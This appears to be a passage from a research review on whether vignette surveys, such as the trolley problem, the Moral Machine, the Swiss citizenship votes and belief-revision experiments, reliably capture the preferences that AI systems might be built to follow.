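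Whether a developer should follow a change depends on what caused it. Keswani and colleagues distinguish "legitimate" changes, such as a person revising her view after thinking about it, from arbitrary ones caused by tiredness, inattention or the time of day. An AI system should keep up with legitimate changes and ignore arbitrary ones. Keswani and colleagues found that it is often impossible to tell the two apart from people's choices alone.

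For example, participants with stable responses relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are the better guide. Or they may have grown tired of reading eight features per patient, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide and a method that gives more weight to recent ones would do harm.

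Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people's answers change. When participants in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study departed from their usual answer on a hard pair, they took a median of 8 seconds, compared with 6 when they gave their usual answer. They also had to confirm every choice in a pop-up window, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. This fits hesitation over a close call better than careless clicking.

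Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested the role of reflection more directly by bringing 241 of their participants back for a third session. They expected a change made for a reason to last. Instead, judgments that had crossed the midpoint between the first and second sessions had about five times the odds of crossing it between the second and third as judgments that had not. They conclude that the changes did not generally persist.

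That conclusion is too strong for an odds ratio of five, which suggests a mixture of noise and lasting change. Since 14% of judgments crossed the midpoint the first time and 12% the second, that ratio implies that about a third of the judgments that crossed the first time crossed back the second. About half would have crossed back if people were varying at random around a fixed view, and none would have if every change were permanent.

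Their other evidence also points to a limited role for reflection. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about or discussing it. These people accounted for 19% of the first round of crossings. Scores for open-minded thinking did not predict who would change, and two other measures of thinking style predicted this only weakly, in opposite directions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people are often poor at reporting why they changed an answer, so the true share of reasoned changes could be higher or lower than 19%.

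Reflection may play a larger part when somebody asks for reasons. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation. Four changed their opinions while explaining them. Six said they were unsure, and some of them added that more information about the patients might change their decision. An interviewer can see why an opinion changes, which a record of clicks does not show. But asking people to justify an answer can itself push them towards one that is easier to defend.

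OpenAI met the same problem when it gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. Its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported that many teams found public opinion changed frequently, "even day-to-day". The company concluded that a consultation should be thorough enough to capture values that are hard to change and recur often enough to detect real shifts.

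The report gives no figures for these changes and no indication of whether the teams surveyed the same people again. This matters because two random samples of 100 people can easily differ by 14 points on an evenly divided question even if nobody has changed their mind. A company that revised its model's rules after every such shift would be responding to sampling error.

### New samples, other countries

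*Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (Cova, Strickland and colleagues, 2018) is the largest check on experiments of this general kind. Experimental philosophers use surveys, many of them built on vignettes, to study how people apply ideas such as knowledge, intention and blame. Twenty research teams in eight countries reran 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015. About 70% replicated, but with only 40 studies, the rate for the whole field could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%.

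The rate also depends on what counts as success. Under one of the looser tests the project considered, a replication succeeds if its effect is at least as large as the low end of the original's margin of error. Of the 34 studies with usable effect sizes, 28 (82%) passed that test. A single failure is also inconclusive. One well-known study that failed in the project has succeeded in several other replications, including one with children.

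Three of the failures concerned differences between demographic groups, although in one the original study found no difference and the replication found one. Three cases are too few for a general rule, but they are a reason for caution about claims that one country or age group wants something different from an AI system.

Researchers have repeated the trolley problem in more places than any other moral dilemma. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) used the side-track case (Switch), the footbridge case (Footbridge) and a third called Loop. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five workers, who survive only because the body of the one worker on it stops the trolley.

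The 70,000 participants were visitors to the Moral Machine website who had chosen its "Classic" mode. On average across the 42 countries, each with at least 200 participants, 81% would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country.

Awad and colleagues compare this with trolley results from 19 countries in Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeated published psychology experiments. People favored the sacrifice more in Switch than in Loop in 17 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 11. The two countries without this pattern had a median of only 39 people per scenario, so chance could easily explain their results. The larger difference between Loop and Footbridge was significant in 16 of the 19 countries.

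A developer needs to know the level of support as well as the order, though, because a rule about pushing people off bridges has to permit it or forbid it. Levels varied a good deal between countries, with the United States among the Western countries most willing to sacrifice and China and Japan among the Eastern countries least willing. With a worldwide average of 51% for Footbridge, even a modest difference between two countries can put their majorities on opposite sides. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, published in 2025, also interprets the earlier research as suggesting that the order is universal but the level is not.

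The differences in level may partly reflect concern for reputation rather than views about the dilemma. In the 23 countries with data, people were more willing to sacrifice where it is easier to form new relationships (a correlation of 0.67 for Switch). Awad and colleagues suggest that endorsing the sacrifice makes a person look untrustworthy, which is a bigger problem where friends are hard to replace. If they are right, some people reject the sacrifice because of how it would look to others, and their answers are weak evidence of what they would want a machine to do.

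The samples may also make countries look more alike than they are. Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of their participants were young, college-educated men. Results from 42 groups of similar people are weaker evidence of a universal pattern than results from 42 representative samples would be. A study described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, found that indigenous people in a remote valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to favor the greater good over moral rules.

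### The same result from the same format

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated two experiments from 2009, this time with 27,502 people in 45 countries. The original researchers had found that people judge a sacrifice more harshly when the killer uses his own physical force, for example by pushing the victim, and that physical force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving other people rather than a side effect.

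Bago and colleagues found that physical force had an effect of 0.29 to 0.51 standard deviations across the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. *Beyond Trolleyology* says they found the preference for Switch over Footbridge in all 45 countries, but they ran their main tests on the three groups, not on each country separately.

The combined effect of force and intention was less consistent. The evidence for it was strong in the West and inconclusive in the East, and in the South it depended on whether the analysis included people who already knew the trolley problem. The effect may still exist outside the West, because after exclusions this part of the study had only 323 participants in the East and 690 in the South, instead of the 1,800 per group that Bago and colleagues had planned.

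Those exclusions removed 81% of participants. More than half of all participants already knew about moral dilemmas of this kind, and others failed attention checks or found the stories confusing. Including everyone in the analysis changed few conclusions, but it produced strong evidence for the combined effect in the East.

Each participant also judged a second story with the same structure, in which a speedboat is heading to rescue drowning swimmers. In the West, where the sample was large, the combined effect was 1.23 points on the nine-point scale in the trolley story but only about half that, 0.64, in the speedboat story. Bago and colleagues can't say why. The speedboat story may have moved people less, or the order of the stories may have affected the answers. In the East and South, the speedboat evidence was inconclusive whichever exclusions the researchers applied.

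Most replications change the people but keep the story, the wording and the response options. If one of those three things produces the result, it will produce it again in every country. Suppose that 80% of people everywhere think a car should ignore some difference between two groups, and the other 20% want it to save the first group. The survey only lets people choose which group to save. If the 80% pick the first group slightly more often, say 55% of the time, it gets 0.80 × 0.55 + 0.20 = 64% of the choices. Teams in 42 countries could repeat this survey and get 64% each time, even though only 20% of people think the car should favor the first group.

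The preference for saving women in Bigman and Gray's two-option questionnaire was a result of this kind. To find out whether a result depends on the questionnaire's format, replication teams have to vary the format too, preferably by randomly assigning several versions within each new sample.

Nobody has done this for the 42-country trolley results. The website's "Classic" mode, like the car dilemmas, offered only two answers, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's scale had a midpoint labelled "Neither". About 11% of their participants' judgments moved onto or away from that midpoint within a week. On the website, those participants would have had to choose for or against the sacrifice.

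## Checking hypothetical answers against real choices

People in 42 countries can give the same answer to a survey and still act against that answer when somebody could really get hurt. Researchers can only find out whether this happens by comparing survey answers with real choices.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose 66% of people in a survey say they would press a button, and 84% of people in a laboratory press it. The gap may arise because people are bad at predicting their own behavior, and/or because the laboratory recruited different people, told them more or gave them other options. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, argue that the two decisions should ideally differ only in that one is hypothetical and the other is real. They report that almost all earlier comparisons used different people for the hypothetical and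 real decisions.

Whether hypothetical answers match real choices matters because researchers often use vignettes to predict behavior. Forster and Neugebauer cite a review of 441 vignette experiments published between 1982 and 2018, of which 45% aimed to approximate real behavior.

A survey can overstate how often people do something and still correctly measure how much a feature of the situation affects their choice. Suppose 80% of respondents say they would lend money to a friend and 60% to a stranger, but only 50% and 30% actually do. The survey overstates lending by 30 percentage points in both cases, but it correctly finds that friendship adds 20 points. These percentages don't show whether the people who said they would lend are the ones who did. That matters when training a model on one person's answers, because the answers need to match that person's choices, whereas setting a rule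 from an average marginal component effect (AMCE) requires the survey to be right about the effect of a feature.

### Electric shocks instead of trolleys

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) staged a trolley problem with mice. Each student in the laboratory saw a shock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The students were told that after 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Other students from the same pool read a description of the scene and said whether they would press the button.

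Of the 192 students with a real button, 84% pressed it. Of the 83 who only imagined it, 66% said they would.

All the students had also rated how morally appropriate sacrifice was in ten standard dilemmas. These ratings predicted what students said about the imaginary button, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (1 would mean no link). For the real button, the odds ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically significant. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behavior. However, students who approved more of sacrifice had fewer doubts and less discomfort about the real decision.

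Psychologists disputed this conclusion in several published replies. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant result and a nonsignificant one do not establish a difference between them. They tested the difference directly and found that it was not significant. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept that their study was too small for that test, but maintain that it had a 97% chance of detecting a link to real behavior as strong as the one they found for the imaginary button. But their published result implies a 95% confidence interval for the real button of roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14, so the real link could have been just as strong, or absent.

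The two groups also differed in timing. Students with the real button had rated the dilemmas one or two weeks earlier, whereas the others seem to have answered everything in one sitting. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people change many of their ratings within a week, so the delay alone would weaken the link between ratings and choices.

Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalyzed the data in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*. The students had rated both the sacrifice and the refusal to sacrifice, and Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other to get a combined score. Each extra unit of that score was associated with an odds ratio of 1.56 for pressing the real button (p = 0.077). Bostyn and Roets object that subtraction wrongly treats the two ratings as equally variable and equally important. They add that a small effect would hardly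 change their conclusion. They seem to be right about predicting individuals, since one extra unit would raise an 84% chance of pressing to only 89%.

Plunkett and Greene also think critics judge trolley dilemmas by the wrong standard. Psychologists use them to find out why the same person approves of pulling a lever but not of pushing a man off a bridge, and the dilemmas could do this even if everybody gave identical answers. This is a good defense of the dilemmas as a tool of psychology, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know what people want a machine to do, because people's answers to a case designed to bring out a conflict between two mental processes may not express settled wishes.

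#### Judging, predicting and doing

Students rated whether a sacrifice was appropriate in the ten dilemmas, but in the laboratory they had to decide whether to press a button. A student can believe that redirecting the shock is right and still be unable to do it, or press the button in a hurry and later think it was wrong. A weak link between the ratings and the button presses may therefore reflect the gap between judging and acting rather than the gap between imagined and real dilemmas. The question "Would you press the button?" is closer to the laboratory decision than a question about whether the sacrifice is appropriate.

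Even there, the direction of the gap varies. In a 2014 study by Gold, Colman and Pulford, participants could click a switch to save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a donated meal, but one other child would lose a meal instead. In the hypothetical version, 91% of British and 73% of Chinese participants said they would click. In the real version, 80% and 49% did. People were less willing to click when the meals were real, the opposite of what happened with the mice. Bostyn and Roets answer that the children were on another continent, would lose the meal weeks later, and would have had no extra meals without the experiment. These differences may explain the reversal, but they also mean that a researcher can't correct a survey by adding a fixed number of points.

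Another possible explanation is that many students doubted the mice would be shocked. On average, they were 55% certain that the mice would not get a shock, so for many of them the choice was closer to a gamble than to a sure harm. However, Bostyn and colleagues found that the results did not depend on how skeptical a student was.

#### Shocking volunteers

In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues used people instead of mice and delivered real shocks. Two volunteers would receive a painful shock unless the participant chose to shock a third volunteer instead. Across two studies with 794 participants, answers to standard dilemmas "moderately" predicted what people did, but in a popular article, *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". The larger study suggests that the mouse experiment missed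 a weak link, although the switch from mice to people could also have mattered.

The researchers varied how close participants stood to the volunteers and, in the second study, the volunteers' gender. Neither significantly affected the choices. The gender result fits survey answers about cars, where most people choose to ignore gender if given that option.

After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and about a third switched. Most who switched wanted to share the harm more equally among the volunteers. Bostyn writes that a participant's first decision did not help predict the second. Two-thirds can still choose the same way twice if one option is much more popular. For example, if 79% of people choose it each time, regardless of what they did before, about a third of people will switch.

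These people may have applied one principle, that nobody should suffer twice while others are spared, to a situation that had changed, but a survey that measured response stability would count them as inconsistent. A vignette usually describes a single decision with no past, whereas a hospital's allocation system or a fleet of cars makes the same kind of decision thousands of times. Respondents might want such a system to consider who has already lost out, but their answers can't reflect this unless the researcher tells them who has.

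Participants also gave reasons that the standard dilemmas leave out. Some thought two people would bear the pain more easily because they had each other. Others did not want to be responsible for choosing the victim, and one said that "fate has decided who was sitting where".

### When there is money to be made

In the mouse and volunteer experiments, participants gained nothing from their choice. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave people a financial reason to let someone else suffer. Each participant received £20 and, in each of 20 rounds, could spend up to £1 to weaken or stop a shock to another person, whose hand they then saw on video. They could keep whatever remained, which a random multiplier could raise to as much as £200. The videos were recordings, and the researchers excluded four people who seriously doubted the setup.

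The 20 people who played for real kept an average of £12.52, while another 26 who only read about the game said they would keep £1.53. Of 88 people who were told about the experiment, 74% predicted the opposite, that participants would do less harm when the shocks were real.

This comparison is partly unfair because people who played could compromise in every round, and spent an average of 37p each time, while the readers answered only one question about whether they would spend the £20 to protect the other person completely or keep the money. A reader who wanted to spend a little to weaken the shocks had no obvious way to say so. In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues gave readers progressively more detail about the situation, and their answers moved closer to real behavior. The £11 gap is therefore partly due to how little detail the readers had, though it would be surprising if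 real money had played no part.

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, used smaller stakes but was able to retest 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley problems four or five years earlier. This time, other participants' $1 bonuses were at stake instead of lives. Participants chose which bonuses to destroy in 15 scenarios, knowing that one of their choices might be carried out. Those who had always minimized deaths in the earlier survey were more likely to always minimize the number of bonuses lost.

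The link survived for a long time, which suggests that hypothetical answers reflect something lasting about a person, though perhaps not a moral view. About 87% of participants minimized the losses in every scenario with bonuses on both tracks, so the analysis depends on a small minority. Only about 14 people ever let the trolley destroy the larger number of bonuses when they could have prevented it. Participants who did well on a test of careful thinking made fewer such choices, and some of the others may have misread the pictures in both studies.

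### Votes on Swiss citizenship

The most favorable result for surveys comes from a real decision that closely resembled a vignette. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held secret ballots on individual foreigners' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, origin, education and other characteristics, then voted yes or no. In *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?*, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013) collected the results of about 2,400 of these votes from 44 municipalities.

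For *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015), Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto surveyed 1,979 Swiss citizens in 2014, all from municipalities that had held such votes. The researchers described invented applicants using seven characteristics from the leaflets, in the same order, and randomly assigned each respondent to one of five survey designs. To match the original voters, they analyzed only respondents aged 30 or over who said they had taken part in the real votes. They later gave one of the designs to students and staff at a university in Zurich.

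For each design, the table shows how far the estimated effects of the characteristics were from their effects in the real votes. The correlation compares the rejections predicted from the survey with those predicted from the real votes.

| Design | Average gap (percentage points) | Largest gap (percentage points) | Correlation | Respondents who accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 56% |
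| Two applicants in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 | Not possible |
| Two applicants in paragraphs, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 | 0.49 | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 0.49 | 70% |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | 0.23 | Not possible |

In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. No other characteristic mattered nearly as much. The best survey design, which showed two applicants side by side and let respondents accept both, reproduced this gap almost exactly.

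An average gap of 2 points is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the 21 effects in the real votes were close to zero. If four of them were about 17 points and the rest about 1 point, a survey that found no effects would be off by only 4 points on average. Three of the five designs did no better than that in the main sample. The correlations are more informative, and the side-by-side table also did clearly best on that measure.

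Forced choice, the format of the Moral Machine, came second on the correlations. It recovered the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants very well, but greatly exaggerated the advantage of having lived in Switzerland for a long time. Under forced choice, applicants born there were 21 percentage points less likely to be rejected. Voters in the real ballots never had to choose between two applicants, but a forced-choice respondent who would accept both still has to reject one, and may use length of residence to decide.

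The format that described a single applicant in a paragraph most closely imitated the leaflets, but it did worst in the main sample on most measures and showed no clear penalty for any origin. Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that respondents paid less attention. Someone who accepts every applicant without reading contributes nothing to the measured effect of origin. If 72% of respondents do that, the other 28% would have to penalize Turkish applicants by more than 50 percentage points to produce the real penalty. Some of those who accepted everyone were surely sincere, but their share rose from 56% to 72% when only the format changed.

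In every design that let respondents accept everyone, they rejected too few applicants. The side-by-side table predicted that voters would reject 21% of the real applicants, but they had rejected 37%. Forced choice was closer only because it fixes the rejection rate at 50% regardless of respondents' views. The survey was therefore a good guide to which applicants voters would favor but a poor guide to how many they would accept.

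The university sample performed worst and did not penalize Turkish or Yugoslav applicants. The Moral Machine's visitors, many of them young and educated, may resemble this sample more than they resemble a country's voters.

### Job applications

Forster and Neugebauer tried to repeat this success with hiring and got a very different result. They sent 3,002 invented applications to employers in Germany who were advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to take a survey about nearly identical applicants. The 480 who completed it each read eight profiles, with a cover letter, résumé and school certificate for each applicant, and then chose whom to invite from a page showing all eight.

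| Comparison | Real applications | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish name instead of a German one | 7 points less likely to get an invitation | No difference |
| Some college without a degree, compared with none | 3 points more likely (not significant) | 5 points less likely |

Even if employers hid their prejudice in the survey, that would not explain the mismatch on education, because nobody needs to be embarrassed about judging applicants by their education. Forster and Neugebauer also looked separately at respondents with little tendency to give socially desirable answers, and at those who took more time. Neither group's answers were closer to real behavior. Restricting the real applications to employers who had also completed the survey made no difference either.

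They cite two earlier studies of hiring with similar results. In one, employers who told an interviewer they were open to hiring former offenders were much less open when one applied.

Taboo alone can't explain why the Swiss survey matched real choices and the hiring survey didn't. Discrimination by origin was illegal in Switzerland too, yet respondents there admitted to as much of it as voters had shown in the secret ballot. Forster and Neugebauer suggest that surveys may work better when the real decision places little burden on the person making it. An interview takes up an employer's time, whereas a vote against a stranger places almost no burden on the voter.

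If this is right, a survey about driverless cars could predict how people would vote on a described rule better than how they would drive or what car they would buy. Nobody has tested this for cars, and two studies that differ in country, decision and design can't show why their results differ.

### Accuracy is not authority

If a citizenship office trained a model on the best of the Swiss surveys, the model would penalize applicants for coming from Turkey. It would accurately reproduce how voters had treated such applicants, but the Swiss constitution forbids discrimination based on origin. The same clause covers gender, age and social position, all of which the Moral Machine varied.

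Switzerland's Federal Court ended these secret ballots in 2003, mainly because applicants have a right to appeal and so must be given reasons for a rejection, which voters in a secret ballot don't provide. The court also warned that voters might reject someone because of their ethnicity or culture.

A developer who chose among the Swiss surveys by how well they predicted real votes would pick the one that reproduced the penalty and reject the university sample, which showed no penalty. The resulting system would predict votes better but be worse for the people the constitution protects. Comparing survey answers with behavior cannot settle whether public preferences should have any authority.

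Voters' wishes were also more complicated than their votes on individual applicants showed. In 2006 the Swiss People's Party collected enough signatures to force a national vote on letting municipalities decide citizenship however they chose, including by secret ballot, with no right of appeal. In 2008, 64% of voters rejected the proposal. Many of that 64% had never voted on an applicant, because the whole country voted on the proposal and only some municipalities had held ballots on applicants. Still, a person can be swayed by an applicant's origin and also want a procedure that prevents this. A survey that only covers individual applicants will miss that second preference.

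The hiring survey, by contrast, predicted real choices poorly but might be a better target for AI than those choices. Employers who treated Turkish and German names alike in the survey may have been describing how they think hiring ought to work. Respondents with little tendency to give socially desirable answers also treated the names alike, which is some evidence that the answers were sincere. A company building a tool to screen applicants would do better to follow those answers than to copy what the same employers did with real applications.

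For many AI systems, we need to predict how people will react to the system's decisions, not what they would do in its place. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang made a related point about the mouse study in *What is the right question for moral psychology to answer?* (2019). They wrote that most of us will never face a real trolley problem, but that we act as "moral backseat drivers", readily judging people who do. The right test of a car survey would then compare people's answers with how they respond to real crashes, for example in complaints, jury decisions or votes.

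### Certain deaths and real risks

Even if people's actions perfectly matched their answers, crash vignettes would still differ from real driving. In the Moral Machine, everyone in the car's path dies and everyone else survives, but a real car can only estimate whether it will hit someone, how badly it will hurt them and who they are.

Suppose a car that brakes in its lane has a 10% chance of killing a child, while swerving would give it a 30% chance of killing an adult. A respondent has said she would spare a child over an adult when one of them is certain to die. Her answer shows that she considers the child's death worse, but not how much worse. If she weighs each death by its probability, she should want the car to swerve only if she considers the child's death more than three times as bad as the adult's. Two people who gave the same answer in every forced choice between a child and an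 adult could therefore want the car to do different things.

Uncertainty about who is in the road changes the answer again. Suppose she considers a child's death 3.4 times as bad as an adult's, and so would want the car to swerve. If the car is only 80% sure that the person ahead is a child rather than an adult, the average weight falls to 0.8 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.92, and she should want the car to stay in its lane.

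People may not weigh risks by expected deaths. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, most people preferred a certain outcome under one wording and a gamble under the other, although the expected number of deaths was always the same. A researcher therefore can't calculate what people want a car to do about risks from their answers about certain deaths, and has to put the risks into the vignette. By varying the probabilities across scenarios, the researcher could find the level of risk at which each respondent wants the car to swerve.

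Many of a car's decisions about risk, such as how much room to leave when overtaking a cyclist, also come long before an emergency. For these decisions, researchers could compare people's answers with their real behavior, which would be impossible for a fatal crash. They could ask drivers how much room a car should leave, measure how much room the same drivers leave on the road, and ask which of the two distances they would want a driverless car to leave.

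## Judging belief-revision vignettes

In some vignettes, people judge what to believe rather than what to do. Suppose you believe that worried people find it difficult to concentrate, and that Alice is worried. You then learn that Alice is concentrating well. Your two beliefs can't both stay as they are, but logic doesn't determine which one to change. You could decide that Alice isn't worried after all, that the rule about worried people is false, or that the rule has exceptions and Alice is one of them.

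Philosophers and computer scientists call this problem belief revision, which means changing a set of beliefs to make it consistent again after new information contradicts it. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) presented Alice's case and eight others to people online. They recommend that AI systems that model human reasoning or interact with people be able to revise beliefs as the participants did.

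### The idea of minimal change

The standard theory, known as AGM, comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It sets conditions for a rational revision, such as accepting the new information and ending up with consistent beliefs. The main idea behind them is minimal change, which means keeping as many of your earlier beliefs as you can. For example, learning that Alice is concentrating well gives you no reason to stop believing that her brother lives in Leeds.

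This still leaves a choice between the rule and the particular belief that Alice is worried. Theorists therefore rank beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment", meaning how strongly a reasoner should resist giving them up. *Belief Change as Propositional Update* (Elio and Pelletier, 1997) describes two opposite views of how to rank them. Some computer scientists protect rules, because a rule such as a law of physics supports many predictions. Others would protect observations, because a rule only summarizes observations and should be given up when one of its predictions fails.

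The size of a change also depends on how a theory represents beliefs. In some theories, your beliefs form a picture of the world, in which Alice is worried and can't concentrate. The smallest correction is to change only the second detail. The corrected picture breaks the rule, so you have to give up the rule.

AGM represents beliefs as a set that already contains everything that follows from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains. Other theories use a list of sentences, called a belief base. Kernel revision, Sven Ove Hansson's method for belief bases, finds each minimal group of sentences that together imply the contradicted conclusion and removes at least one sentence from each group. The only such group here consists of the rule and the belief that Alice is worried, so removing either one is enough.

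### What people gave up in earlier experiments

The table compares results for problems with the same structure as Alice's, including the simplest problems from the 2025 work. The percentages for Byrne and Walsh don't add up to 100 because some of their participants changed neither belief.

| Study | People | Content | How they answered | Changed the rule | Changed the particular belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
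| Elio and Pelletier | 60 | Science fiction | Chose one of three revisions | 86% | 14% |
| Politzer and Carles, implausible rules | 36 | Everyday life | Denied or doubted one belief | 91% | 9% |
| Politzer and Carles, plausible rules | The same 36 | Everyday life | Denied or doubted one belief | 44% | 56% |
| Byrne and Walsh | About 14 | Science fiction | In their own words | 33% | 41% |
| Revlin and colleagues | 84 | Invented stories | Kept one of two beliefs | 43% | 57% |
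| Vasileiou and colleagues | 62 | Everyday life | Explained the contradiction | 82% | 18% |

Two of Elio and Pelletier's three options meant rejecting the rule, so people choosing at random would have rejected it two-thirds of the time. In a later experiment with everyday stories, 35 students had two options, rejecting the rule or keeping it, and they rejected it in 82% of their choices.

Elio and Pelletier also tested whether people follow any of four formal definitions of minimal change and found that they don't. For example, participants read that four statements were either all true or all false, then learned that the first was true and the last two were false. They tended to call the second statement uncertain, although a formal rule could have given it a definite value.

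Politzer and Carles (2001), in *Belief Revision and Uncertain Reasoning*, noted that earlier studies had not always let people express doubt. They let 80 business students in Paris either deny or doubt each belief. The students chose doubt 77.8% of the time and denial 16.6%. Leaving out the option to doubt creates the same problem as a car survey that offers no way to ignore age, because people who would have said "I'm not sure" have to reject something.

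In their second experiment, Politzer and Carles varied how plausible the rule was. One plausible rule was "If the teacher is absent, the lecture will be canceled", and its implausible partner was "If a chair is lacking, the lecture will be canceled". The same people nearly always changed the implausible rules but changed the plausible ones less than half the time. Politzer and Carles also discuss Elio's *What to Believe When Inferences are Contradicted* (1997), in which people tended to keep a rule if few circumstances could make it fail, though the pattern was weaker in some experiments.

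The order in which people learn things also affects which beliefs they revise. In *Contradictions and Counterfactuals*, a 2002 study of 28 students, Byrne and Walsh give the example of a rule that a car stalls if it is out of petrol. You can first believe that the car is out of petrol and then learn that it didn't stall, or first believe that it didn't stall and then learn that it is out of petrol. The rule and the information are the same in both cases, but students changed the rule 33% of the time in problems with the first order and 54% of the time in problems with the second. Those who changed the rule rarely called it false. More often they reinterpreted it, for instance by writing that one thing doesn't necessarily lead to the other.

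In *Counterfactual Reasoning*, Revlin, Calvillo and Ballard (2005) found that students tended to keep a rule when asked to suppose something that conflicted with it. The students read that all of King William's knights have swords, and then had to suppose, for instance, that one of his knights had a battle-ax. Across all the problems on paper, students kept the rule 68% of the time. Another group, who saw the knight as a Lego figure they could change to fit the story, kept it 88% of the time. But supposing something is different from learning it. People may keep a story's rules because the story depends on them, and still give up a rule about real people when someone breaks it.

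### Three experiments on explanations

Vasileiou and colleagues draw on Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2013) and earlier psychology, which suggest that people faced with a contradiction first look for an explanation, then change whatever beliefs it affects. If Alice can concentrate because she has learned to cope with worry, the rule may fail for other people too, so the revision may go further than consistency requires.

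The nine problems came in three types. Some had a single rule. Others added a second rule, such as "worried people have insomnia", and the new information contradicted only one of the two. In the most complex type, the new information contradicted both.

In the first experiment, participants explained each contradiction in their own words. The researchers classified an explanation as "non-minimal" if it implied that a rule was false or had exceptions, and as "minimal" if it denied the particular belief. In the second experiment, new participants received an explanation, for example that people with effective coping strategies may be able to concentrate even when worried. They then said which statements they would keep, discard or alter.

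The third experiment replaced each general rule with four statements about specific cases. For example, the rule that sugary drinks give you energy became separate statements about orange juice and cola, each for Tom and for Sarah. Participants again received an explanation, and the researchers counted how many statements each person changed.

| Experiment | People | What counted as non-minimal | Non-minimal answers |
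|---|---|---|---|
| Own explanations | 62 | Changing a rule | 416 of 499 (83.4%) |
| Supplied explanations | 60 | Changing a rule, or more than two statements | 413 of 483 (85.5%) |
| Supplied explanations, specific cases | 60 | Making more changes than consistency required | 317 of 472 (67.2%) |

These percentages leave out the 11% to 13% of answers that the researchers couldn't classify. In the experiment with specific cases, people averaged 2.14 changes in the simplest problems and 2.87 in the middle type, where one would have been enough. In the most complex type, they averaged 3.81, where at most two were necessary.

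Vasileiou and colleagues conclude that people prefer belief revisions guided by explanations, even when those revisions discard more beliefs than necessary. An AI system that always makes the smallest change could therefore diverge from what people expect, and the researchers want such systems to allow larger changes.

*Human-Aware Belief Revision* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) had already proposed a method for this. The method adds the explanation to the person's beliefs, then removes enough beliefs to restore consistency, provided the rest still imply the new information. It doesn't have to remove as few as possible. The earlier paper reported the same data for the first experiment. Its other experiment supplied explanations for only the two more complex types of problem, and 92.3% of the classified answers were non-minimal.

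### Why the answers pointed to the rule

The researchers told participants in the first experiment that the new information was true "for a fact", so they were not supposed to reject it. The few answers that disputed it were not classified. This is reasonable for studying which old belief people give up, but it excludes a common response. Elio and Pelletier cite considerable evidence that people often ignore, reject or reinterpret information that conflicts with what they believe. For example, someone who hears from a chatbot that Alice is concentrating well may not believe it.

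The question "Why did Alice not find it difficult to concentrate?" also encouraged participants to keep the particular belief, because it called for a cause, and a good cause usually leaves that belief in place. If asked why a struck match didn't light, most people would suggest that it was wet, not that nobody had struck it. The researchers inferred from such explanations that participants had revised the rule. But someone who says the match was wet may never have believed that every struck match lights, in which case they have revised nothing. A more neutral question would have been "Which of these statements do you now think is false, if any?"

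Supplying the explanations made the result even less informative. Each one described an exception to a rule, and participants learned that it came from a trustworthy source. Anyone who accepts that some worried people can concentrate has already accepted that the rule doesn't hold for everyone. The 85.5% therefore partly measures how many people drew the obvious conclusion from the explanation.

To find out whether explanations in general lead people to change rules, researchers would also need to test explanations in which the particular belief is false, such as that Alice had faked her worry to get out of a meeting. If most people who read this kept the rule and stopped believing that Alice was worried, explanations would still be guiding their revisions, but the preference for changing rules would have disappeared. Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly assigning people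 to an explanation of either kind, or to none.

The fall to 67.2% in the third experiment is hard to interpret because the definition of "non-minimal" changed along with the problems. A participant who altered one general rule counted as non-minimal in the second experiment, but one who altered a single specific statement counted as minimal in the third. The percentage could have fallen even if people reasoned the same way in both.

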